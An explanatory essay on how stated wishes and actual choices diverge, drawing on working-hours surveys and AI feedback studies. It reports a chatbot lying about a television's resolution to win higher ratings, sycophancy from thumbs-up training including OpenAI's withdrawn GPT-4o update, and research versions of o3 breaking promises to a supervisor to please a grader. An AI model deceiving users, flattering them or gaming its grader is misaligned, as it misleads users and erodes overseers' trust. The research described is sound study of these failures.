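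Changing jobs helps, but Knaus and Otterbach found that it resolves mismatches between actual and desired hours far less often than it would if people could choose their hours freely across jobs. Many people who moved stayed overemployed or became overemployed. Overemployed men who changed employers cut their weekly hours by about 27 per cent of the gap they had reported, while underemployed men who did so increased their hours by about 77 per cent of their reported gap.

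These figures don't show that wishes for shorter hours are less real than wishes for longer ones, because a wish can predict only what someone is able to carry out. If few employers offer 33 hours, even an accurate report of wanting 33 will be a poor predictor of hours worked. By contrast, a worker who has given up on shorter hours and now answers "40" will go on working 40, so her answer will look like an excellent measure of what she wants. Ranking measures by predictive success alone will therefore favour wants that have already adapted to circumstances.

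### Do people fare better when the gap closes?

To apply the welfare standard, researchers need to measure how well a person's life is going, and they usually do this by asking about satisfaction. The Danish respondents rated several parts of their lives from 1 to 6, and the averages in 2008/09 were as follows.

| Satisfaction with | Want more hours | Want the same | Want fewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
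| Amount of leisure | 4.44 | 4.39 | 3.61 |
| Financial situation | 3.82 | 4.47 | 4.75 |
| Working conditions | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.69 |

People who wanted fewer hours were about 0.8 points less satisfied with their leisure than people who were content with their hours. They were also more satisfied with their finances, so they weren't dissatisfied with everything. Their wish to give up money for time fits both ratings. Bonke and Schultz-Nielsen also cite studies with broader measures. In Germany, a mismatch between hours worked and hours wanted went with lower satisfaction with work, life and health, and a 2009 study by Wooden and colleagues found a similar pattern for quality of life in Australia.

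Such differences don't show that closing the gap would help, because a person who is unhappy for other reasons may blame her hours. Following people whose mismatch ended is more informative. In the Danish data, these people's satisfaction with working conditions rose by only 0.07 points more than that of people who were content with their hours in both years. The confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.3, so a modest benefit remains possible. Among people who had been content with their hours and no longer were, satisfaction fell by 0.23 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

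The comparison also mixes people who got the hours they wanted with people who came to want the hours they had. Those who stopped wanting a shorter week had cut their week by only about half an hour on average, which doesn't show how many of them got the cut they wanted. The 0.07 is therefore weak evidence of what happens when someone acts on the wish. "Working conditions" also covers much more than hours. Satisfaction with leisure, where the wish for fewer hours shows up most strongly, would be a better outcome to use.

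Infante and colleagues also criticize satisfaction scores because people asked to judge their lives give too much weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. After five minutes of questions about overtime, people may give a gloomier answer about life in general. Asking about happiness instead of wants would still leave wording effects, just different ones.

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Jarosch and colleagues estimate that the German hours gaps cost €28.20 per worker per week. This calculation assumes that the hours people say they want are the best for them, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption.

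### Shorter weeks at the same pay

Changes that workers don't choose avoid some of these difficulties. Jarosch and colleagues point to work by Lepinteur (2019) on how shorter working weeks in Portugal and France affected well-being, and to company trials of shorter hours. But the trials, including the four-day-week trials of 2025, kept pay unchanged, whereas the German survey question is about working fewer hours for less income.

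The simple utility function used for the invented worker shows how much this matters. Suppose three people each earn €20 an hour and work 40 hours a week. One wants 33 hours, one is content with 40 and one wants 45. Their employer cuts everyone to 33 hours. The table gives each person's weekly gain or loss in euros.

| Desired hours | Pay falls with hours | Pay stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | +15 | +155 |
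| 40 | −12 | +128 |
| 45 | −26 | +114 |

With total pay unchanged, all three are much better off, even the one who wanted a longer week, mostly because their hourly pay rises by about 21 per cent. Every participant in a trial could therefore be delighted, whatever hours they wanted to work.

Such a trial could still test desired hours if its organisers asked people beforehand how many hours they would want if their pay changed in proportion. If the wish is real by the welfare standard, people who wanted fewer hours should gain more than those who were content with theirs. In the example the difference is €27 a week, much smaller than the gain both groups share, so the organisers would need a large sample to detect it. After the trial, they could also let everyone choose between the old week and the short one at lower pay.

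Legal cuts in working hours raise the same question about what happens to pay. They also shorten the hours of colleagues and rivals, so a rise in well-being after a cut wouldn't show that any one worker would be happier working 33 hours while everyone else still worked 40.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

AI developers can apply the welfare standard more directly by asking for feedback later. In ordinary training on human feedback, a rater judges a response before anyone knows its outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this timing rewards a model for raising people's expectations.

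A hypothetical shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but no set in the shop has it. In the paper's scoring, she gets 1 if she buys the cheapest set that meets her requirement, −1 if she buys one that doesn't, and 0 if she buys nothing. A chatbot that falsely claims one set has 8K might leave her 90 per cent sure of it, so she would expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. With an honest chatbot, she would buy nothing and get 0. She would therefore rate the lying chatbot 0.8 higher than the honest one at the end of the conversation, but 1 lower after unpacking the television.

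Her immediate rating is an average over the outcomes she expects, and the chatbot can influence what she expects. A rating in hindsight depends on what happens, which the chatbot can influence only through her actions. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues have an AI model simulate them and show the rater the results before she gives her rating. The simulation may be wrong, but as long as it doesn't draw on what the chatbot told her, the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her about the outcome.

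Researchers trained small open models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses, with a larger language model playing both customer and rater. When feedback was immediate, the simulated customers' ratings rose during training while the true value of their decisions fell. Then 200 people tried two versions of the shopping adviser.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
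|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers look equally good in the first row, but the first adviser left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings were detectably related to the value of the decision only with the second adviser, so training changed both how good the advice was and how far a developer could trust the ratings.

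The result is convincing for this task, partly because the task is simple. The researchers knew what a good outcome was because they had told each participant what to look for in a product, and the consequences arrived within minutes. But nobody can assign a worker her ideal week, and a simulation of how she would feel after two years of working 33 hours would be largely guesswork.

Hindsight also corrects people's mistaken beliefs about consequences, but it doesn't account for changes in what they want. If an AI turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he would then give it an excellent rating.

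A more technical difficulty, which Liang and colleagues don't test, is that developers usually collect comparisons, which record how often one outcome beats another but not by how much. Suppose advice A turns out 1 unit better than advice B nine times in ten, and 20 units worse the tenth time. Raters who each see one outcome of both will prefer A in 90 per cent of cases, and the Bradley-Terry formula will put A ahead by 2.2. But on average, A leaves people 1.1 units worse off than B would. For advice on medicine or investments, developers would need raters to say how good or bad each outcome was.

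### How the standard picks the signal

Even in the shopping experiment, choosing the signal that best predicts later choices doesn't single out one signal. A customer's rating right after the conversation presumably predicts whether she buys, while her rating in hindsight should better predict whether she keeps the product. Buying and keeping are both later choices, so a developer still has to say which one to predict, and a company that earns its money on the sale has a reason to pick buying.

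A student can get homework help from two assistants, one that gives her the answers and one that makes her work them out. She uses the first far more, so a log of her use is the best guide to which she will open tomorrow. If the second prepares her better for the exam, her exam results are a better guide than the log to what helps her learn. To find out which assistant she endorses, someone would have to ask her after the exam, when she knows what each kind of help led to.

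Her answer might surprise a developer who had looked only at the exam. She may have taken the course because it was compulsory and spent the hours she saved on one she loved. In that case, by her own standard, the assistant that gave her the answers served her well, and the exam measured the wrong thing. Or she may wish she'd had access only to the other assistant.

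## What people tell AI systems they want and what they reward

Researchers can at least test whether a person's earlier choices or their reports better predict their later choices. They give an AI one or the other and count how many of the later choices it gets right. Ellis and Huang did this with 267 Americans and a set of gambles.

### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt to guide an AI that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the first 13 choices and another copy the prompt, and had both predict the new choices. The AIs' decisions could determine a person's bonus, so people had a reason to write a useful prompt.

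| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The written prompt | 71% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over prompts is statistically reliable but amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Either AI could have gotten most of its correct answers without knowing anything about the particular person.

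Two choices did as well as the prompt, as long as they were informative. In an easy pair, one lottery is clearly better, so almost everybody picks it and the AI learns little. Harder pairs worked better, and so did pairs designed to expose a well-known inconsistency. Suppose someone prefers a guaranteed $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40. If both chances are divided by four, she is choosing between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $40. By the standard theory of choice under risk, she should still prefer the $30, but many people switch to the $40.

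Each person could show up to four inconsistencies of this kind. Each one lowered the prompt's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points and the choices' accuracy by 2.6. Prompts and choices were about equally accurate for people who showed none, but choices were about seven points more accurate for people who showed all four. Perhaps people can write down what they like only when it follows a simple rule, and otherwise have to show it through their choices.

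Ellis and Huang attribute the prompts' poorer results to how they were written. When Claude wrote the prompts, an AI that followed them got 73 per cent right, statistically no different from the 74 per cent for the choices themselves. So a written prompt can convey the information in the choices. But Claude wrote its prompts from the same 13 choices and used about six times as many characters as people did, so its success doesn't show that people could have described their tastes if they had tried harder. Prompts written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than people's own.

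The comparison also favours choices over prompts, because many of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones. If an AI has seen someone choose between two lotteries, it can more easily predict her choice between two similar ones. Prompts might do better if the AI had to choose something less similar, such as her pension fund, but nobody tested this.

People also had to pick one of the two AIs to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than chance. This comparison included just under 200 people, too few to rule out a slight ability to tell which AI was better. Since a single question moves a person's score by almost eight points, some of the "better" AIs were only lucky.

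The study judges each AI against what people chose later, so it cannot show that a choice was mistaken. If someone writes "always take the higher average payout" and then, tempted by a sure thing, takes the lower one three times, an AI that copies her lapses scores better than one that follows her prompt. She might well say afterwards that the prompt was right. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when, for example, she gives too much weight to the present.

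### Stated tastes in reading

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with 60 readers. Each reader filled in a survey about their habits and tastes, including their favourite genres and how much they valued qualities such as rich characters. They then chose between passages of about 150 words in 100 pairs. A small language model trained on 90 of a reader's choices correctly predicted about 76 per cent of the rest. The best method based on survey answers was right in 62 to 63 per cent of cases.

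The 76 per cent figure overstates the models' accuracy. The researchers tested each model after every one of ten rounds of training, on ten pairs at most, and kept its best result. A program that guessed at random on ten pairs, and did so ten independent times, would average 74 per cent on its best attempt. Successive rounds of training are far from independent, so the overstatement is smaller than this comparison suggests, but it could still be considerable.

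Results without this problem are much closer. OpenAI's o4-mini got 61.4 per cent right when it was given only a reader's survey answers and demographic details. It got the same share right when it was instead given a profile that another model had written from 90 of her choices. Choices probably contain more information than the survey, but this experiment doesn't show how much more.

Chung and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the survey helped so little. Its questions may have missed what matters to people when they read a short passage, 60 readers may be too few to learn how tastes translate into choices, or the stated tastes may be misleading. The first seems plausible, because someone who loves crime novels may love them for their plots, and a 150-word passage is too short for a plot.

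### Priorities, text features and requests

Chen and Zheng examined this translation problem in PRISM's ratings of AI responses. Before talking to any model, 1,396 participants rated how important seven qualities were to them, such as factuality, creativity and safety. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. For each quality, the researchers let the weight a person gives it depend on her stated priority:

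weight = β + γS.

Here S is how important she says the quality is compared with the other six, and β is the weight at average importance. If people reward what they say matters to them, γ is positive. The average γ depended on how one measures the qualities.

| Measure of a quality | Example for "factual and informative" | Average γ |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
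| Twelve text features, combined to fit people's perceptions | The mix that best predicts how factual people find a response | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | How factual other participants found that model's responses | 0.85 |

People who prioritised a quality did tend to favour models that others found strong on it. The effect vanished when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it doesn't just reflect some people having a stronger preference for good models in general. Someone who measured only the text features would have wrongly concluded that stated priorities are unrelated to what people favour.

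The effect is small, though, at less than one point on a 100-point scale, while ratings within a conversation typically span 52 points. Perceptions averaged over many people are also more reliable than a count of capitalised words, which may explain part of the difference between the rows.

Response length, which the survey left out, was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, and people also perceived longer responses as more factual. However, the models had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words, so longer answers in this dataset may often have been more adequate.

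Participants did mention length in their written comments. Seven per cent asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 per cent for longer ones, counting only the requests that a set of automatic rules detected. These requests tracked ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, and this was still true when the researchers used only earlier conversations. By the main estimate, someone who asked for brevity every time would give length almost no weight. (That is an extrapolation, and the rules missed about four-fifths of the requests.)

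A request for a shorter answer is also a stated preference, but it matches what people reward better than a general priority does. This may be because anyone can see how long an answer is.

Personal information did little to improve predictions of individuals' ratings. A model fitted to everybody's ratings put 65.8 per cent of pairs of responses in the right order. Adding people's written requests, the most useful personal information, raised that by 0.13 percentage points, or about one pair in 770. A more flexible model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve the predictions, and adding demographic details made them worse.

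People differ in how much they favor longer answers. On the researchers' scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in 11 prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to identify who those people are. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

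### The same people two years later

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the PRISM participants back, and 530 returned. Each talked to four models at once, without knowing which was which. Most of the models were built on the same small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, though some of the prompted ones used a larger Llama.

| Model | How often people chose its first response | Average rating compared with the generic model |
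|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Generic, with a description of the user in its prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Trained on everyone's earlier ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained on everyone's earlier ratings and adjusted to this user | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Pooled ratings alone produced three-quarters of the improvement in ratings, so this experiment, like Chen and Zheng's, suggests that personal information adds little. Models given a description of the user did poorly, but they also wrote shorter answers, and people tended to choose longer ones. After adjusting for length, people were no longer significantly less likely to prefer these models, so the result doesn't prove that telling a model about its user backfires. Some of the descriptions also summarised the user's past ratings, so they weren't purely statements of what the user wanted.

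People's stated preferences had hardly changed. When shown the description of a good AI that they had written in 2023, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although the share of them using AI models daily had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. It is easy to agree with one's own words, but people could also edit the description, and fewer than half did.

Kirk and colleagues also recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These signs of engagement matched people's stated favourite in only 30 to 39 per cent of cases, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance. Engagement is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they prefer. A person may write a lot to a model because she enjoys it, or because she has to keep correcting it.

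Participants' explicit answers were not fully consistent either. They ranked their highest-rated model first in 69 per cent of cases. Still, people found methods that learn from explicit judgments or wishes more acceptable than methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits, rating them 74 and 52 respectively on a 100-point scale.

Some researchers use an AI to simulate users instead of asking them. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic details, wishes and description of their values, then asked it to rank the models the participant had talked to. It picked the participant's favourite 40 per cent of the time. Its average ranking of the four models closely matched the human one, except that it swapped the top two. Self-descriptions may therefore be enough to simulate a group's average preferences but not an individual's.

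### Gaps without an employer

A worker who says she wants to work 33 hours a week but works 40 may know exactly what she wants and be unable to get it, because her employer sets her hours or because she might lose a promotion to a colleague who works longer. A rater comparing AI responses faces neither constraint. She can see every response and pick whichever she prefers, so if her ratings don't match what she said she wanted, the cause must be something else.

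She may know her own tastes only roughly, as seems true of many of the people who wrote prompts about lotteries. She may also be responding to surface features, such as length, that she wouldn't list among her values. Or she may be consistent, and the researcher has chosen a bad measure of what she meant. This last problem barely arises with hours, because 33 and 40 are in the same unit, while "factual" and a count of capitalised words are not.

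Neither field has found one source of evidence that is always better. In Denmark, wanting fewer hours was only weakly linked to the hours people worked years later, but we can infer what people want from Washington State pay records only because some of them changed employers. For the lottery players as a group, choices predicted somewhat better than prompts, but the prompt did better for 28 per cent of individuals. A plain request for shorter answers also gave information about people's ratings that their general priorities did not.

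### When approval and interest part

Whether people reward what is good for them is a separate question from whether their reports predict what they reward. Kirk and colleagues had an AI score the models' conversations for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, on a scale from 1 to 10. Training on people's ratings raised the score by 0.50. It also raised relationship-seeking, where a model poses as a friend, by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46.

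People rewarded all three traits. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity went with 4.88 more rating points, each point of sycophancy with 2.25, and each point of relationship-seeking with 1.11. Multiplying these by the increase in each trait suggests that roughly 2.2 points of the rise in ratings came from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. These are correlations, but they suggest that most of what training on ratings added was useful, though it also added flattery.

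Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the longer-term effects of flattery, but they cite a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophancy makes people behave less prosocially. In one experiment, people discussed a real quarrel with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who relied on either measure would have chosen the sycophantic version.

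Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

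An invented example shows how a useful extra signal can tip the balance. A user announces that he is leaving his job to sell hand-painted umbrellas. An honest answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0.2 on thumbs, while a gushing one scores 0.4 and 1. If thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: (1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8w

gushing: (1 − w) × 0.4 + w × 1 = 0.4 + 0.6w.

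The honest answer wins as long as the weight w is below about 0.43. A developer could raise w from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing which answer wins, but at 0.5 the honest answer would no longer win.

Before OpenAI released its new version of GPT-4o, a small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. The trial tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. In its first statement, which a forum user reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

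This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it includes no data. Because the company changed several things at once, nobody outside it can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The account still illustrates how different kinds of feedback can agree and all miss the same harm, since ratings, comparisons and usage all reflect how people feel about a response soon after reading it.

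Social media companies have had this problem for longer. In an audit of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared posts chosen by its engagement-based ranking with posts in chronological order. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side.

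If behaviour and wishes disagree, should a designer simply ignore behaviour? Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2024 for a third course, which is to infer the mental state behind the behaviour instead of only predicting what people will do. Suppose a user opens 60 per cent of the angry posts she sees and 37 per cent of her friends' posts. A system that predicts clicks will rank angry posts first. But suppose she opens some posts on impulse, whatever she thinks of them, and opens the rest only if she values them. Write i for the share she opens on impulse and v for the share she values. Then

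share opened = i + (1 − i) × v.

If i is 50 per cent for angry posts and 10 per cent for her friends' posts, then v is 20 per cent for angry posts and 30 per cent for her friends' posts. Her friends' posts now rank first, although her clicks haven't changed.

The correct ranking depends on the two values of i, which can't be estimated from clicks alone. If she opened nothing on impulse, the original ranking would be right. An observer of working hours has the same difficulty separating what people want from how well they pursue it. To estimate i, a designer could delay opening posts by a few seconds for a random group of users and see which clicks disappear, though some users might give up on posts they wanted to read because they were in a hurry. The designer could also ask people which posts they were glad to have read.

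### Training against a flawed signal

Developers use people's feedback to change the AI system that produces the responses, which can turn a small flaw into a large one. An economist who misreads a survey on hours, by contrast, doesn't change the workers' answers.

Suppose an assistant writes 500 answers to a question, and their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. Five of the answers contain flattery, which raises their ratings by 5 points without improving their quality. The average rating then overstates the average quality by only 0.05 points. But if the developer keeps only the top-rated answer, it will almost certainly be one of the five flattering ones, and only about 1.2 points better than average. If the ratings were accurate, it would be about 3 points better. If the developer then trains the assistant to write more answers like the one it kept, flattery will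 become common.

A model may also learn to pursue the grader's approval in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one long training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A model that follows the developer and one that follows the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers had to create conflicts between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

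They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described an OpenAI automatic grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what, and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. This contrast matters because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that the developer wants it too. Each copy then got a task it could not finish without a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

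| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version behaved far better than the early one when it had learnt that the grader valued honesty, and far worse when it had learnt the opposite. A developer who tested only the first case would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy.

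These documents described situations much like the test, which could have exaggerated the effect. But Højmark and colleagues had already found a similar trend with conflicts about trivial programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the models had not just become more responsive to whatever they had read. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others, and the researchers don't know why.

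The models in these experiments were research versions rather than the o3 that OpenAI released. A program scored their code, so applying the result to human raters is an inference. People's mistakes vary more than a program's, so a model should gain less from learning any one rater's quirks. But if most raters liked long or flattering answers, that shared preference would be nearly as consistent a target for a model as a program's mistakes.

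## Using choices and reports together

If most raters like long or flattering answers, more ratings won't expose the bias, but a different kind of evidence might. Combining choices with reports seems promising because they tend to be wrong for different reasons. Employers limit the hours people can choose, and the wording of a question affects the hours they say they want. But combining the two helps only under certain conditions.

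### Two signals, two distortions

Take again the workers who value weeks of 20, 30 and 40 hours at V = 0, 1 and 0.5. As before, their choices reflect V(h) + log g(h), where g(h) is the share of jobs with h hours, and 80 per cent of jobs have 40 hours. An interviewer now asks the people in 40-hour jobs which week they would like. Suppose their answers also follow the logit formula, but reflect

V(h) + r(h).

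Here r(h) stands for anything besides their tastes that makes people more or less likely to report h hours. It might come from the question's wording, a norm about hard work, or resignation to the present job. Suppose the question invites people to start from their current week of 40 hours, so that r(40) = 1.5 and r(h) = 0 for the other options.

| | 20 hours | 30 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
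| Free choice, or answers without distortion | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| Choices among the jobs on offer | 5.9% | 16.1% | 78.0% |
| Answers with the pull towards 40 hours | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |

The choices and the answers both wrongly put 40 hours first. An economist who pooled equal numbers of each would put 40 hours ahead of 30 by about 1.27, when 30 is really ahead by 0.5. She would also be more confident than with one source, because she would have twice as much data.

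Comparing the sources doesn't help her either, because subtracting one from the other cancels V and leaves log g(h) − r(h). With three options, each source supplies two independent numbers, so she has four numbers but six unknowns: two differences each in V, log g and r.

A rival account fits both the choices and the reports perfectly. In this account, nobody's answers are distorted, people prefer 40 hours to 30 by 1, and 40-hour jobs are only 1.8 times as common as 30-hour jobs. It is simpler than the truth because it doesn't need r, so a researcher who favours simple explanations would choose it.

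### Changing the conditions

The economist can make progress if something changes g or r and leaves V alone. For example, she could randomise the wording of the question. Suppose a random half of the workers get a version that doesn't mention their present week, and 30.7 per cent of them name 40 hours, compared with 66.5 per cent of those who get the original version. Because the versions were assigned at random, the difference must come from the wording. The lead of 40 hours over 30 is 1 with the original version and −0.5 with the new one, so the effect of the wording is 1.5.

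But this measures only the difference between the two questions, so it doesn't show that either is unbiased. The same figures would appear if the first question were neutral and the second pushed answers 1.5 hours away from 40. Both questions might also share a bias, for example if people like to sound devoted to their families.

A change in the workers' own hours can tell her more, if she is willing to assume how the pull works. Suppose a law turns their 40-hour jobs into 30-hour jobs, with pay falling in proportion, and the interviewer repeats the original question. If the pull attaches to whatever week a person has now, it moves from 40 hours to 30. The answers become 6.7, 82.1 and 11.1 per cent, so 40 hours now trails 30 by 2. Write d for the true lead of 40 hours over 30, and a for the pull. Then

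before the law: d + a = 1

after the law: d − a = −2,

which gives d = −0.5 and a = 1.5, both correct. She couldn't have learnt this from choices, because after the law nobody can choose 40 hours.

The calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong at 30 and 40 hours and that tastes don't change. If people came to like their shorter week, so that d fell to −1.1, the second equation would give −2.6. She would conclude that d = −0.8 and a = 1.8, mistaking part of the change in taste for a stronger pull.

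A new job can also change both the options and the pull, without any new law. But people decide when to change jobs, and they may do so because their tastes have changed.

### Combined estimates of working hours

Economists first tried to separate tastes from job offers using behaviour alone. *Hours Restrictions and Labor Supply* uses a model in which each worker sees a limited number of jobs. It puts the average gap between actual and desired hours at about ten a week, with desired hours inferred by the model rather than reported by workers. Arthur van Soest, Isolde Woittiez and Arie Kapteyn added job offers to a Dutch model in 1990. Euwals (2000) notes in *Female Labour Supply, Flexibility of Working Hours, and Job Mobility* that such models fit significantly better when they allow for restrictions. In *Desired and Actual Labour Supply of Unmarried Men and Women*, Euwals and van Soest (1996)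 name the lack of part-time jobs as an important source of those restrictions.

When few people work 30 hours a week, survey answers can help show whether such jobs are scarce or people don't want them. Bloemen (2008), in *Job Search, Hours Restrictions, and Desired Hours of Work*, models unemployed people who receive random job offers, each with a wage and a number of hours. They accept an offer if it is better than continuing to search. The hours they work therefore depend on both the offers they get and their tastes, and Bloemen uses their reported desired hours to tell the two apart.

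In a 2002 working paper version, Bloemen compares how well three variants of the model reproduce unemployment spells, hours worked and desired hours, and what each implies for policy. One variant uses no reported wishes, and the other two link reports to people's best hours in different ways. Comparing different links is sensible because each is an assumption about r.

Using choices and reports together means Bloemen can simulate the effects of policies, such as whether lower unemployment benefits would push people into jobs with hours they don't want. Forecasts of untried policies depend on tastes in a way that forecasts under present conditions don't. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the high tax on new cars had varied too little for economists to learn from past changes. Researchers instead estimated what car owners want, then simulated a lower tax on new cars and a higher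 one on petrol. In the simulation, most citizens gained, tax revenue rose and carbon dioxide emissions fell. If the estimated tastes were wrong, though, the forecast could be wrong too.

Euwals comes closest to estimating both the pull in people's answers and the limits on their hours. The study followed 1,642 employed Dutch women between 1987 and 1989 and assumed that

reported desired hours = λ × true desired hours + (1 − λ) × actual hours + error.

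The estimate of λ is 0.26, so actual hours have nearly three times as much weight in the answers as true wants do. For the invented worker, who works 40 hours and says she wants 33, the formula without its error term implies that she truly wants about 13 hours a week. That figure is unreliable because the random error in a single answer is typically about five hours, not much less than the seven-hour gap she reports.

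The pull is probably also overstated. Actual hours partly reflect what people want, as Euwals points out, and the model includes all of that in the pull. The Dutch survey also used a filter question, so women who said they were satisfied with their hours never gave a desired number. Euwals set their desired hours equal to their actual hours. These cases make up nearly three-quarters of the observations on women who stayed in their jobs, and they must account for some of the pull.

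Still, allowing for the pull changes the conclusions. The table shows how much of the gap between actual and desired hours women closed within a year.

| Women who | Reports taken at face value | Allowing for the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their job and wanted more hours | 24% | 16% |
| Kept their job and wanted fewer | 7% | 12% |
| Changed jobs and wanted more | 62% | 75% |
| Changed jobs and wanted fewer | 66% | 34% |

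At face value, changing jobs works equally well in both directions. With the correction, it mainly helps women who want more hours. (The two columns measure the gap differently, since the model makes true gaps nearly four times as large as reported ones.)

To separate wants from other influences, Euwals assumes that a woman's age, children and husband's circumstances affect the hours she wants but don't directly affect whether she changes jobs or how her hours change. These facts do help predict the hours women want. But having a toddler may make it harder for a woman to change jobs, whatever hours she wants, and if so, the assumption is false.

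Euwals also hoped that regional conditions such as unemployment would predict who changes jobs without affecting what they want. These conditions hardly predicted job changes, so the correction for who moves depends on the assumed distribution of the random terms. Few women changed jobs, and of those who did, only 41 had said they wanted more hours and 47 fewer. When Euwals left out students, or women working under 20 hours, the 75 per cent fell to about 60. The finding that hours have little flexibility within jobs is therefore more convincing than the exact difference between the two groups of movers.

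### Reports as a way to sort people

Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, avoid having to specify r. They use people's answers to identify which people are alike, which doesn't require the answers to be accurate. For example, one job-seeker might report a 90 per cent chance of taking a job whatever it offers, while another might report 90 per cent if the wage is high and 10 per cent otherwise. Both may be exaggerating, but their answers still show that they differ.

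They apply this to the question of how much poor health keeps older Americans out of work. Directly comparing ill and healthy people is misleading if the ill were already less keen to work. Suppose half of all people are keen to work and the other half are reluctant. Suppose also that half of all people are ill, and that the shares out of work are as follows.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant workers | 50% | 40% |
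| Keen workers | 20% | 10% |

Illness adds 10 percentage points in both groups. But if 80 per cent of the ill are reluctant and only 20 per cent of the healthy are, then 44 per cent of the ill and 16 per cent of the healthy are out of work, a difference of 28 points. Méango and colleagues would group people by their survey answers and weight the groups by their shares of the whole population:

rate if everyone were ill = ½ × 50% + ½ × 20% = 35%

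rate if everyone were healthy = ½ × 40% + ½ × 10% = 25%.

This method recovers the 10 points. The reluctant workers may have said in the survey that illness would give them an 80 per cent chance of being out of work, when the real figure is 50. The exaggeration does no harm, because the method uses the answers only to sort workers into groups. The method fails if reluctant workers want to seem industrious and so answer exactly as keen ones do.

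The real data come from the Health and Retirement Study. In 2016, participants under 65 estimated how likely they were to be working in two years in various states of health. In 2018, they reported their health and whether they were working. Taken at face value, the 2016 answers imply that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The estimate from actual behaviour is lower, and the estimate that combines answers and behaviour is close to it. If the answers captured the relevant differences between people, exaggeration in the answers was a bigger problem here than hidden differences between the ill and the healthy.

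The result depends heavily on the same people having supplied both the answers and the behaviour. Often the two come from different surveys, partly because researchers worry that asking people about a decision will influence it. Méango and colleagues can then calculate only a range. In the invented example, the rate if everyone were ill could lie anywhere between 27.5 and 65 per cent, and the rate if everyone were healthy between 10 and 40 per cent. These ranges overlap, so a researcher couldn't tell whether illness keeps people out of work.

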